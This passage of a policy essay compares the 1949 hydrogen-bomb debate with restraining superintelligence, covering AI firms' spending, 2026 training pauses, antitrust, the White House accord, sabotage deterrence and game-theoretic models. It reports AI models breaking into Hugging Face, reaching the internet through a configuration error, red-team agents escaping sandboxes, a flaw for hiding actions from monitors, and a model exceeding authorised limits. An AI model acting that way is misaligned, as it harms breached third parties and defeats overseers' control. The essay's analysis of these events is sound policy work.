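Estimates of what Anthropic is worth are less reliable. The figure of about $1.5 trillion that circulated in October came from a Reuters report about investors, cited by Khaleej Times without naming them. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares, so reports of its current revenue still rely largely on unnamed sources.

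Much of the money goes into data centres. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, up from about $640 billion planned in January. These totals include some warehouses and offices. Truman's $300 million would be roughly $4 billion in today's money, which the four companies now spend in less than two days.

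Anthropic mostly rents its computers. Since late 2025 it has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, which Yeni Şafak compares with nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. At the third quarter's pace it would be about six years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, which is close to the total if one includes contracts that Anthropic could still cancel or has only planned. Anthropic rents some of its computers from a competitor, SpaceXAI, which makes the model Grok. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready.

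### The cost of slowing down alone

AI companies' customers move quickly to the newest models. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old. If it released nothing for six months, all its models would be in the age group that now brings in less than a fifth of its revenue. Freely downloadable models are often much cheaper than the best paid ones, and trail them by only about four months, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited in Yeni Şafak.

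The 80 per cent figure, however, measures the danger to a company that slows down alone. Customers leave an old model because a better one is on sale, and if every company stopped, they would have no better model to switch to. A joint slowdown would cost the leaders much less, provided it also bound the companies a few months behind them. Otherwise those companies would catch up and compete on price.

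Staff can leave as well. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The board took him back within five days. A board that tried to stop AI development, which OpenAI's was not doing, would face the same threat, especially from employees who own shares. Employees can also punish a company for going too fast by leaving. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone.

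Debts are harder to escape than customers or staff, because Anthropic owes its minimum payments whatever happens to its business. A pause would not make the rented chips worthless, since they could still run existing models, but Anthropic signed the contracts expecting rapid growth. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. The business plan therefore depends on something that many proposals to restrain superintelligence would forbid.

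Investors can hold companies back too. After the third-quarter results, the four big spenders lost $900 billion in market value in a day, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Google, Meta and Amazon were spending more cash than they took in. More expensive capital could slow AI development more than any pledge has, but it would slow safe and dangerous work alike, and a company short of money might cut safety spending first.

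War on the Rocks describes the heads of AI companies as beholden to investors and shareholders, without any democratic mandate. They do lack a mandate, but the claim that they are beholden needs qualifying for Anthropic. Its public shareholders will have no say in how it is run, which the Los Angeles Times criticizes in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Mowshowitz finds that the founders will largely control the company through a special share for as long as enough of them stay. The seven founders could therefore decide to stop development, and shareholders could sell their shares but not overrule them. The founders have nevertheless told investors that Anthropic will not slow down unilaterally.

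### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop some work in 2026, and OpenAI stopped without waiting for its rivals to promise anything.

| Company | What stopped | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and some riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training |
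| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, autumn | The start of training its next model | At least six weeks |

Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July during tests of this kind of agent. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume once it had been made safer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path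 to Astra*.

OpenAI wrote that the changes involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitored.

In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. It then sent teams of agents to attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving the work into offline environments.

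Outsiders examined these defences but did not decide when training could resume. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

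At the end of September OpenAI also cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns. Cho, an economics editor at the JoongAng Ilbo in Seoul, saw this as part of the same troubling trend as the July attack. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was GPT-6.1 Astra, that OpenAI had planned to release it in October, and that it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A company that shelves a release keeps the model from customers but still has it and may use it for research.

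Anthropic had described its own summer pause in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The later delay to its next model, which Amodei mentioned in his second essay, is the only item in the table that postponed the start of a new model's training.

These episodes refute the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible. They are weaker evidence that a company would give up a capability. OpenAI's two general pauses lasted a total of 25 days, about a fifth of the four-month gap between the best paid models and the free ones. Amodei wanted a slowdown of a year or two. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to pause, since it could expect lawsuits if its agents kept breaking into other people's computers. It used both pauses to make it safe enough to continue training. The GAC's majority wanted the Super never to exist, so a safer laboratory would not have satisfied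 them.

### Asking for a slowdown while leading the race

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing AI development. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) points out that the company had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. After the employees' letter in July and Amodei's essay in September, critics suspected the leading companies of trying to lock in their lead. China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, called the proposed arrangement a club with membership rules drafted before the guest list.

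Four AI subscribers filed the lawsuit in that headline. On 18 September they asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable. Their lead lawyer also thinks that AI could kill everyone, and objects to leaving safety to private agreements between profit-making companies. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that the plaintiffs do not object if a company decides on its own to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object if companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation.

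An AI company that slows down alone breaks no law but may lose customers to its competitors. If the companies agree to slow down together, customers have no better alternative, but a court may treat the agreement as a conspiracy against those customers under American antitrust law. Amodei asked the government to mediate such talks or at least make them possible. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work on safety. An exemption would matter more for limits on the pace of development, since those would reduce what customers can buy. Truman's advisers didn't face this problem because the AEC had no competitors.

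Proposals are difficult to use as a test of self-interest, because a sincere safety advocate and a would-be cartel could make the same one. Both would want rules that also bind the companies close behind, the advocate because a follower's superintelligence would be just as dangerous, and the cartel because competition from followers lowers prices. The details of a proposal would be better evidence of motive. Limits that apply only to the most advanced training restrict the leaders first. Requirements that every small developer hire auditors and lawyers, or any agreement on prices, would be much more suspicious.

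### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is about the AI that companies are already training and selling, not superintelligence in the usual sense. On the same day Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

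Each company that signed the accord promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into other computer systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee receives the reports. Trump called this "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* lists what is missing: penalties, a supervising agency, standards for who counts as an independent auditor, and any duty to publish the audits. The signatories also haven't agreed what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, so a company could learn that its model was dangerous and keep training it without breaking the accord.

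CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on some dates. The companies are to form internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls a month later. They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised. If a company broke a public promise, a regulator or an investor might also argue in court that it had deceived people, but that would punish the deception without stopping the training.

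### Advisers with and without a stake

The GAC advised the government from inside, in a secret report. Its members could not sell hydrogen bombs or own shares in them. Oliver Buckley probably came closest to having a commercial interest. He was president of Bell Laboratories, whose parent company, AT&T, took over managing Sandia, an atomic weapons laboratory, two days after the GAC's meeting ended. But AT&T had agreed to run Sandia without profit or fee, and Buckley signed the majority annex, which advised against the new weapon.

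This is a good reason to trust the committee's motives, though money isn't the only source of bias. Several members had helped create the fission bomb, and the Super would have used reactor neutrons needed to make plutonium for fission bombs. Critics could also say the members had grown attached to a moral position. Secrecy made it easier for them to be frank, because they had no public to alarm or impress. But it also kept most other physicists from checking their forecasts, and almost everyone who might have supported Fermi and Rabi's proposal from hearing of it.

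People who warn about AI today mostly do so in public, so other researchers can dispute what they say. The best evidence is harder to check, because it comes from tests of unreleased models and AI companies choose what to publish. Many of the people giving these warnings also profit from the technology.

A warning against one's own product is usually more credible than praise for it. This is less clear for an AI company, because saying that its product could end the world also advertises the product's power. Anthropic's prospectus offers a little evidence on whether such warnings are sincere or promotional. If talk of danger sold shares, a company would be expected to emphasize it there. More than 90 pages cover risks, some of them existential, but CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a specialist on share offerings who says that long lists are common. Companies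 also include risks so that investors cannot later sue over them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing compared with what it says elsewhere and tries to sound like a normal company. This counts against the theory that the warnings are advertising.

A warning is even better evidence when the speaker gives something up to make it. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, so he gave up money as well as a job. Cho finds the insiders' warnings too serious to dismiss as a plot against latecomers such as China. That is a fair judgement of their sincerity, but people who give up a fortune for a belief can still be wrong.

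The profit motive matters most when advice serves the adviser's interests. Amodei's warning that AI is dangerous could bring expensive regulation on his company, while his claim that stopping is infeasible and undesirable supports the company's continued existence. He may be right about both, but an outsider has more reason to seek a second opinion on the second claim. The GAC's members had no comparable stake when they told the government to stop.

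### The powers a government still has

The investor Erik Torenberg thinks elected governments should make the decisions about technologies of this kind. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026), he imagines that a fast-food and weapons company called McBombalds invented the atomic bomb in 1945. Its chief executive, Oppenheimer, offers Truman the bomb with a switch that disarms it over cities, while the company keeps unrestricted bombs. Torenberg finds it hard to see why Oppenheimer should have more control over the weapon than the president. Torenberg's firm invests in technology companies, so he has an interest here too. His argument is still strong, but it is about using a weapon that already exists. He assumes that the choice is "no longer whether to build such weapons", which was the choice Truman had over the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

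Torenberg was writing about a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models without limits on surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The department then ended its contract with Anthropic and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". War on the Rocks reports that the courts have found this unlawful. The government used its economic power against a company trying to restrict the use of AI, and judges then limited that power.

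Truman approved the hydrogen bomb in a seven-minute meeting, but he had less power over private companies. In April 1952, during the Korean War, he ordered the government to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In June, while the Atomic Energy Commission was preparing to test the bomb, the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't seize the mills without authority from Congress.

Congress can give a president such authority. In 2023 Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that made companies report very large training runs and the results of safety tests. He did not claim the power to forbid the runs, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In June 2026 Trump set up a voluntary arrangement for officials to examine advanced models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act,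 which would require risk management and independent evaluation, and that several states have passed their own laws. A Super Intelligence Force of four senior officials has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Truman's special committee of three took 73 days. Like that committee, the new group starts with a narrow question, because its job is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World".

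A government can also put pressure on AI developers' suppliers. Advanced AI needs scarce chips and enormous data centres, and a few companies provide most of both. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply it and resell its products. If Congress authorised it, an agency could influence many developers through perhaps a dozen firms, far fewer than in most industries.

It would still be a different kind of decision from Truman's. The 1949 project needed the president's approval to go ahead, whereas AI companies carry on unless somebody makes them stop, so each additional person who can veto restraint makes it less likely. Having more companies also makes it less likely that all of them will hold back. If five companies each had an 80 per cent chance of holding back, and decided independently, the chance that all five would do so is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. Real companies watch one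 another, so a promise to hold back if the others do could improve those odds considerably, if antitrust law allowed it.

At least inside the United States, a law requiring a licence for every large training run would restore the default of 1949, when the hydrogen bomb could not be built without government approval. Congress would have to pass the law, probably over the current president's objections, and the courts would have to uphold it. The official in charge of licences would then face much the same lobbies as Truman did, along with companies that owe hundreds of billions of dollars for chips.

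## What coming second costs and what coming first risks

A licensing law could stop American companies from building superintelligence, but it would have no force in China. A government that holds back alone needs to know how badly off it would be if its rival went ahead. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee (GAC) thought the United States would still be safe. The six signatories of the majority annex argued that building an American Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if the Soviets used theirs, reprisals with America's "large stock of atomic bombs" would be "comparably effective". Fermi and Rabi also thought the stockpile was enough for retaliation.

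### The atomic stockpile

At the end of 1950 the United States had 298 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had five. If each American bomb destroyed as much as the Hiroshima bomb had, all 298 would have destroyed slightly less area than four Mikes. But the committee's claim was about deterrence. The Soviet Union had fewer than 150 cities of more than 100,000 people, so the Air Force had about two bombs for each. A country that already has enough bombs to hit every large enemy city gains much less than 80 times the threat from a bomb that destroys 80 times the area.

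Some American bombers would not have reached their targets, and a surprise attack might have caught others on the ground. Soviet hydrogen bombs would have made such an attack easier, because fewer planes would have had to get through. This is probably the best military argument for the Joint Chiefs' view that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets to have the weapon if America did not. The chiefs called voluntary renunciation "foolhardy altruism". Their worry about other countries' reactions also had some merit, since an atomic stockpile large enough to deter Moscow might not have reassured America's allies.

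American officials didn't know how few bombs the Soviets had, so their 60-to-1 lead reassured them less than it might have. Early in 1950, after Britain arrested the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, Brigadier General Herbert Loper estimated the most that Moscow could have achieved. He concluded that the Soviet stockpile might equal or exceed the American one, and that Soviet hydrogen bombs might already be in production.

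Oppenheimer later testified that the committee had wanted to avoid a thermonuclear race even if America could stay a couple of years ahead. He thought the United States had more to lose than the Soviet Union if both had the weapon, because more Americans lived in big cities. The committee and the chiefs therefore disagreed about the benefit of coming first as well as the danger of coming second.

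### York's alternative histories

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York estimated how far behind the United States would have fallen if it had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the United States gave up the Super in early 1950, and that the Soviet Union ignored this and still produced its partly thermonuclear device in August 1953. By then the United States would have had King, its 500-kiloton fission bomb, and the Soviet device would have roughly matched it in explosive power.

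York thought this test would have shocked Washington into a crash programme. The actual programme took 33 months from Truman's announcement to the Mike test, so one begun in August 1953 at the same pace would have reached a comparable test in the spring of 1956. He thought the later programme would probably have been quicker, because it would have had broader support, results from the boosting tests of 1951, and much better computers.

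| | First Soviet superbomb | First American superbomb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | November 1955 | November 1952 |
| York's likely case | 1957 or 1958 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| York's worst case | November 1955 | September 1955 to April 1956 |

In York's worst case, the United States would have tested its superbomb between two months before the Soviet Union and five months after. York thought a gap of a few months would not have mattered, because getting from a prototype to a large number of weapons usually takes several years, and America could produce them faster. In his likely case, the United States would have held back for more than three years and still tested first.

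The likely case depends on what Soviet designers learned from Mike. York thought the test showed them that a much better design existed, and that its fallout may have given them clues to it. Yuli Khariton, who directed the Soviet weapons laboratory, later denied that the fallout had helped, but news of the explosion could have been enough to spur them on. Both cases also assume that Americans would have found the Teller–Ulam design on schedule. The idea came during calculations for George, a test that York describes as a response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. Without George, it might have come later. York relied on boosting and better computers to make up for the absence of George, which is plausible, but nobody can say when Teller and Ulam would have had the idea.

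York's calculation is also about delay. In his scenario, the United States starts building the weapon as soon as the Soviet test alarms it, which is closer to Fermi's position than to the majority's view that nobody should ever produce it. If the United States had kept to the majority's advice, it would have had to rely on fission bombs indefinitely. York thought even this would have been adequate if the Soviets had got the Super first. But the disadvantage would have grown once missiles replaced bombers, because a thermonuclear warhead gives a much larger explosion than a fission warhead of the same weight.

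### What could replace the stockpile

The United States and China already have stockpiles of nuclear weapons, which would still deter an invasion unless superintelligence could neutralise them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest it might do so by finding submarines, locating mobile missile launchers, or designing a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. They distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", in which one country can subdue others with cyberattacks or advanced drones while everyone's nuclear deterrent still works.

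The political scientist James Fearon is less worried about the deterrent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites his argument that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. York's point about prototypes supports him, because someone would still have to manufacture the sensors and interceptors after a machine had designed them. Cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons are a more serious worry because they would need no factories. The paper also cites the view that people who speculate about how a superintelligence might beat a nuclear deterrent are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This comparison is a good warning against confidence, but a government can't use it to estimate how much risk it is running.

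Even if nuclear deterrence survives, it protects against much less than the GAC needed it to. A government might threaten nuclear war over an invasion, but it would hardly do so because a rival's companies had taken over most of the world's industries. Missiles deter a government because it has cities to lose, and they can't deter an AI system that has escaped its developers' control in the same way.

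A country that held back might also be able to catch up quickly. Freely downloadable models now trail the best paid ones by only about four months, and Rendall and his colleagues mention the argument that espionage could make any lead short-lived. A country that had kept its chips and researchers could start a crash programme once its rival went ahead, as the United States does in York's scenario.

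How much a lag matters depends on how fast the leader is moving. If automated researchers could make ten years of progress in one, as Aschenbrenner expects, a four-month lag would equal more than three years at the old pace. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this creates a dilemma for people who want to race. If progress is gradual, other countries can keep up, so coming first gives no decisive advantage. Progress sudden enough to give one would also make the system much harder to control. A country that tries to catch up by stealing its rival's model also acquires any flaws it has.

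Even a real lead may not last. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that the United States had the atomic bomb to itself for only four years. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

### Threatening to sabotage the rival

A country that gives up building superintelligence can still sabotage a rival's attempt. Hendrycks and his colleagues base their proposed deterrent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, on this idea and model it on mutual assured destruction. In their account, a government would begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt a model or disrupt its training. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the building. They argue that rivals would have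 good reason to do this whether they expected the project to succeed or to escape control, and that leaders who understood this would not start such a project.

They think the attacker has the advantage. Missiles can destroy any data centre above ground, while building one underground would take three to five times as long and could raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. An underground centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and hostile employees.

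Fermi and Rabi's annex contains a faint precedent. They wrote that America's atomic bombs gave it the means to retaliate for "the production or use of a 'Super'". The word "production" is startling because it implies that the United States might attack a country for building a weapon. They did not develop the idea, and nobody seems to have taken it up.

A threat to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project is hard to make credible. The sabotage has to come before superintelligence exists, on evidence that may be unclear, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable explosion. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders who still think of superintelligence as science fiction would attack a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless computing. They add that leaders might take the risk if they could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. By then it might be too late,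 since the developer could have copied the model to somewhere the attacker didn't know about.

The threat has little historical support either. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack, although it had a nuclear monopoly in the first case and an overwhelming advantage in the second. Their best example of successful sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

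Katzke and Futerman agree that states would be tempted to attack a rival's project, but they consider this one of the main dangers of a race. An attacker might persuade itself that a limited strike would lead only to a limited war. Hendrycks and colleagues try to reduce this danger by having governments agree on the order of escalation, put data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish threatening projects from ordinary services. These precautions are sensible, but they require some of the same cooperation as a treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium partly because nobody can verify one. They would answer that the threat of sabotage, unlike a bare promise, gives governments a reason to accept inspections.

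Sabotage is still the closest counterpart to the atomic stockpile, because it gives a country that holds back from building superintelligence a way to respond to a rival that goes ahead. It is a less reliable deterrent than the stockpile, and carrying out the sabotage could start the war that both countries want to avoid.

### The danger to the builder

A government could build a hydrogen bomb and store it with little danger to itself, because the bomb normally harms people only when someone tests or uses it. Superintelligence might harm its builder without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon, so coming first has a risk that Truman did not face.

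Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing implies a danger to the country that builds superintelligence first. Supporters of racing say superintelligence would let one country defeat any other, including a nuclear power. If so, a system that escaped control could also defeat the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman think the same assumption makes an escape more likely, because methods that control today's systems may not work after a sudden leap in ability. Developers would have little time to find better methods, and a race would encourage them to use that time to move faster instead.

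Their claim about severity is hard to dispute once one accepts the assumption. Their claim about likelihood is weaker. Rapid progress leaves less time for safety work, but we can't infer from this how likely that work was to fail in the first place. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the overall odds, but Hendrycks and his co-authors consider losing control "highly likely and the default", at least for fully automated AI research at top speed.

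Aschenbrenner, whose case for racing they are all answering, worries about losing control of a superintelligence, but he worries more about what an authoritarian government would do with one that obeyed it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reviewed Aschenbrenner on his blog and found the reassurances about control fairly weak, but he thought AI might help bad people destroy the world decades before it could decide to do so itself. One reader replied that any system powerful enough to give China a decisive advantage would also be outside China's control. The reader also asked whether an arms race would make sense if physicists had calculated that a large enough bomb really would ignite the atmosphere.

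These writers' main disagreement is over whether superintelligence could be powerful enough to dominate the world and still follow orders. If there is a long period in which it could, coming second is terrible and coming first is fairly safe, but if there is no such period, the winner gains nothing. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, rejects both possibilities because he doesn't expect superintelligence. He thinks a country loses nothing by giving it up, though it can still do damage by chasing it.

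The Manhattan Project's scientists are often quoted on how much risk is acceptable. As Hendrycks and his colleagues tell it, Oppenheimer asked Arthur Compton what chance of igniting the atmosphere he would accept, and Compton said three in a million. They fear that a government in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more. Katzke and Futerman quote Compton, from a 1959 article, as saying it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. That was easier to say in 1959 than in 1942, but it shows that at least one leader of the bomb project didn't regard coming second as the worst outcome.

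Katzke and Futerman add that even an obedient superintelligence could end democracy in the country that built it, because whoever controlled it could overpower everyone else at home. This would harm the country, but perhaps not a leader who expected to control the superintelligence. Talking about what "the state" prefers can hide this difference.

### A game between two states

A simple game can represent both the harm of coming second and the risk of coming first. Two states each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. The payoffs to us if there is no catastrophe are invented for illustration.

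| Our choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 6 | −10 |
| Build | 10 | 3 |

The rival has the same payoffs. Each project also has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the other project, and a catastrophe is worth −90 to both states.

Suppose first that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 6 to us, and building is worth

10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p.

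This is more than 6 only if p is below 4 per cent.

Now suppose that the rival builds. If we hold back, only its project can cause a catastrophe, so our payoff is

−10(1 − p) − 90p = 80(1 − p) − 90.

If we build too, both projects have to be safe, which has probability (1 − p)². Our payoff is

3(1 − p)² − 90[1 − (1 − p)²] = 93(1 − p)² − 90.

Building is better when 93(1 − p)² is greater than 80(1 − p). Dividing by 93(1 − p) gives 1 − p > 80/93, so p must be below 13/93, or about 14 per cent.

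Below 4 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Between 4 and about 14 per cent, it is an assurance game, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does and build if the other builds. Above 14 per cent, each state does better by holding back even if its rival builds, because a second project adds too much danger.

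Experts' estimates of the risk are judgements, not measurements, and they span all of these ranges. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction are often around 5 per cent, which falls just inside the range for the assurance game. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe from racing, which would be just above the upper threshold, partly because between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers in a large survey put the chance of such disasters at 10 per cent or more.

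How much we need to trust the rival in an assurance game also depends on p. Suppose the rival holds back with probability q, whatever we do. If p is 10 per cent, holding back is the better choice when q is above about 36 per cent. If p is 5 per cent, q has to be above 89 per cent, because building alone is then nearly as attractive as mutual restraint.

Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence produces an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma". In their own illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10, building alone 2, a race 1 and holding back alone 0. (Their table makes sense only if the second state's payoff comes first in each pair.) With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if q, the chance that the other state also holds back, is above one in nine. This is why they think that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But the result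 depends on their making mutual restraint five times as valuable as building alone. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent and otherwise accepted the payoffs used here would need much better verification.

### If coming second is cheap

The lower threshold doesn't depend on the cost of coming second, since it compares two outcomes in which the rival holds back. The upper threshold depends on it a great deal. If holding back alone is worth R when nothing goes catastrophically wrong, building against a rival that builds is better when

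p < 1 − (90 + R) ÷ 93.

| Value of holding back alone (R) | Risk above which holding back pays even if the rival builds |
| --- | --- |
| −90, as bad as the catastrophe | never |
| −50 | 57% |
| −10 | 14% |
| 0 | 3.2% |
| 3, no worse than a race | any risk at all |

The GAC's belief about the atomic stockpile corresponds to the last row. If a state's existing bombs deter the rival's new weapon, the state loses nothing by lacking that weapon and shouldn't build it even if the rival does. That belief alone would not have ensured mutual restraint. When p is below 4 per cent, each state would still build if it expected the other to hold back, so the game becomes chicken, in which each hopes the other will give way. The majority annex avoided this problem because its signatories also thought the Super's military advantages were small compared with its dangers. If building alone is worth no more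 than mutual restraint, the lower threshold also falls to zero.

For the hydrogen bomb, p was close to zero, because a stored bomb does not escape. The dispute in 1949 was therefore almost entirely about payoffs. If the Joint Chiefs were right about coming second, the game was a prisoner's dilemma, and Truman should have built the bomb whatever he expected Stalin to do. The GAC could not reply that building it was likely to destroy the United States. People who want to restrain superintelligence can make that argument, and if they show that the risk is high enough, they don't also have to show that coming second would do little harm.

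In the −90 row, the government considers domination by a rival as bad as extinction. In Katzke and Futerman's example, such a government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't, so it builds. This reasoning holds only if building first removes the danger from China. By the same reasoning, the government should hold back if an agreement brought the Chinese risk below 10 per cent.

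The game can also be used to estimate the value of sabotage. Suppose a rival's project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Holding back and doing nothing is then worth −14. Sabotage with an even chance of restoring mutual restraint raises the value of holding back to −4. If the attempt might also start a nuclear war as bad as the catastrophe, it is worth making only when the chance of war is below about 12 per cent.

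The game treats the two projects' failures as independent, but companies in both countries use similar methods, so their systems might fail for the same reason. If it were certain that either both would fail or both would succeed, a second project would add no danger, so building would always be the best reply to a rival that builds, and the upper threshold would disappear.

The game also assumes that each project is as safe in a race as it is alone. If racing doubled each project's risk from p to 2p, the upper threshold would fall from 14 to about 4.7 per cent. These two corrections have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger.

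Roussel and colleagues drop another simplification, that the two states are equally far ahead. In their model a state can race, which makes it faster but adds a risk r of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which makes it slower but removes the risk. They measure the catastrophe's cost, C, in units of what a safe victory is worth. For evenly matched states, their formulas say that pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses when

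C ≥ W(1 − e^(−r/σ)) ÷ 2r − 1,

and the best reply to a rival that races when

C ≥ (1 − r)W(e^(r/σ) − 1) ÷ 2r − 1.

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and σ measures how uncertain the contest is. With r at 15 per cent, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, they drop to 0.8 and 5.9. Restraint is therefore easier in their model when losing does less harm, as in the simpler game.

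The result is less reassuring when one side is ahead. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, a leader that would win 95 per cent of the time if both sides raced equally hard should pause even if its rival races, because it would probably still win. The laggard should then race unless a catastrophe would be about four times as bad as victory would be good. A country that is far ahead, as Trump says the United States is, could therefore slow down, but its restraint might be the laggard's best chance to overtake it.

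The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited. The moratorium in the paper's model is milder than the prohibition the institute wants. When both states pause in the model, one still wins the contest, but more slowly and with no risk of catastrophe, so the model describes a safe slowdown better than a world without superintelligence.

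## Whether a rival would hold back too

In an assurance game, a government should hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, so the best American choice in 1949 depended on a guess about what Stalin would do. The United States could have tried to bring about Soviet restraint in three ways: by stopping and hoping the Soviet Union would follow, by promising restraint and inviting the Soviet Union to promise the same, or by negotiating a treaty with inspectors and penalties.

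### Example, pledge and treaty

The six members of the General Advisory Committee (GAC) who signed the majority annex saw a refusal to build the Super as a unique opportunity of "providing by example some limitations on the totality of war". Dean Acheson heard this argument from Oppenheimer and Conant that autumn and could not understand it. His assistant for atomic energy, Gordon Arneson, recalled in 1969 that Acheson had asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example". Arneson was remembering the words twenty years later, but Bundy's account in The New York Review of Books agrees on the substance. Acheson's advisers were unanimous that he had to assume the Soviets were going ahead, and Bundy adds that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason for expecting Moscow to follow the American example.

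Acheson's objection is hard to answer if the aim was to change Soviet behaviour. It is weaker as an objection to the recommendation itself, because the majority wanted the United States to give up the Super whatever the Soviet Union did.

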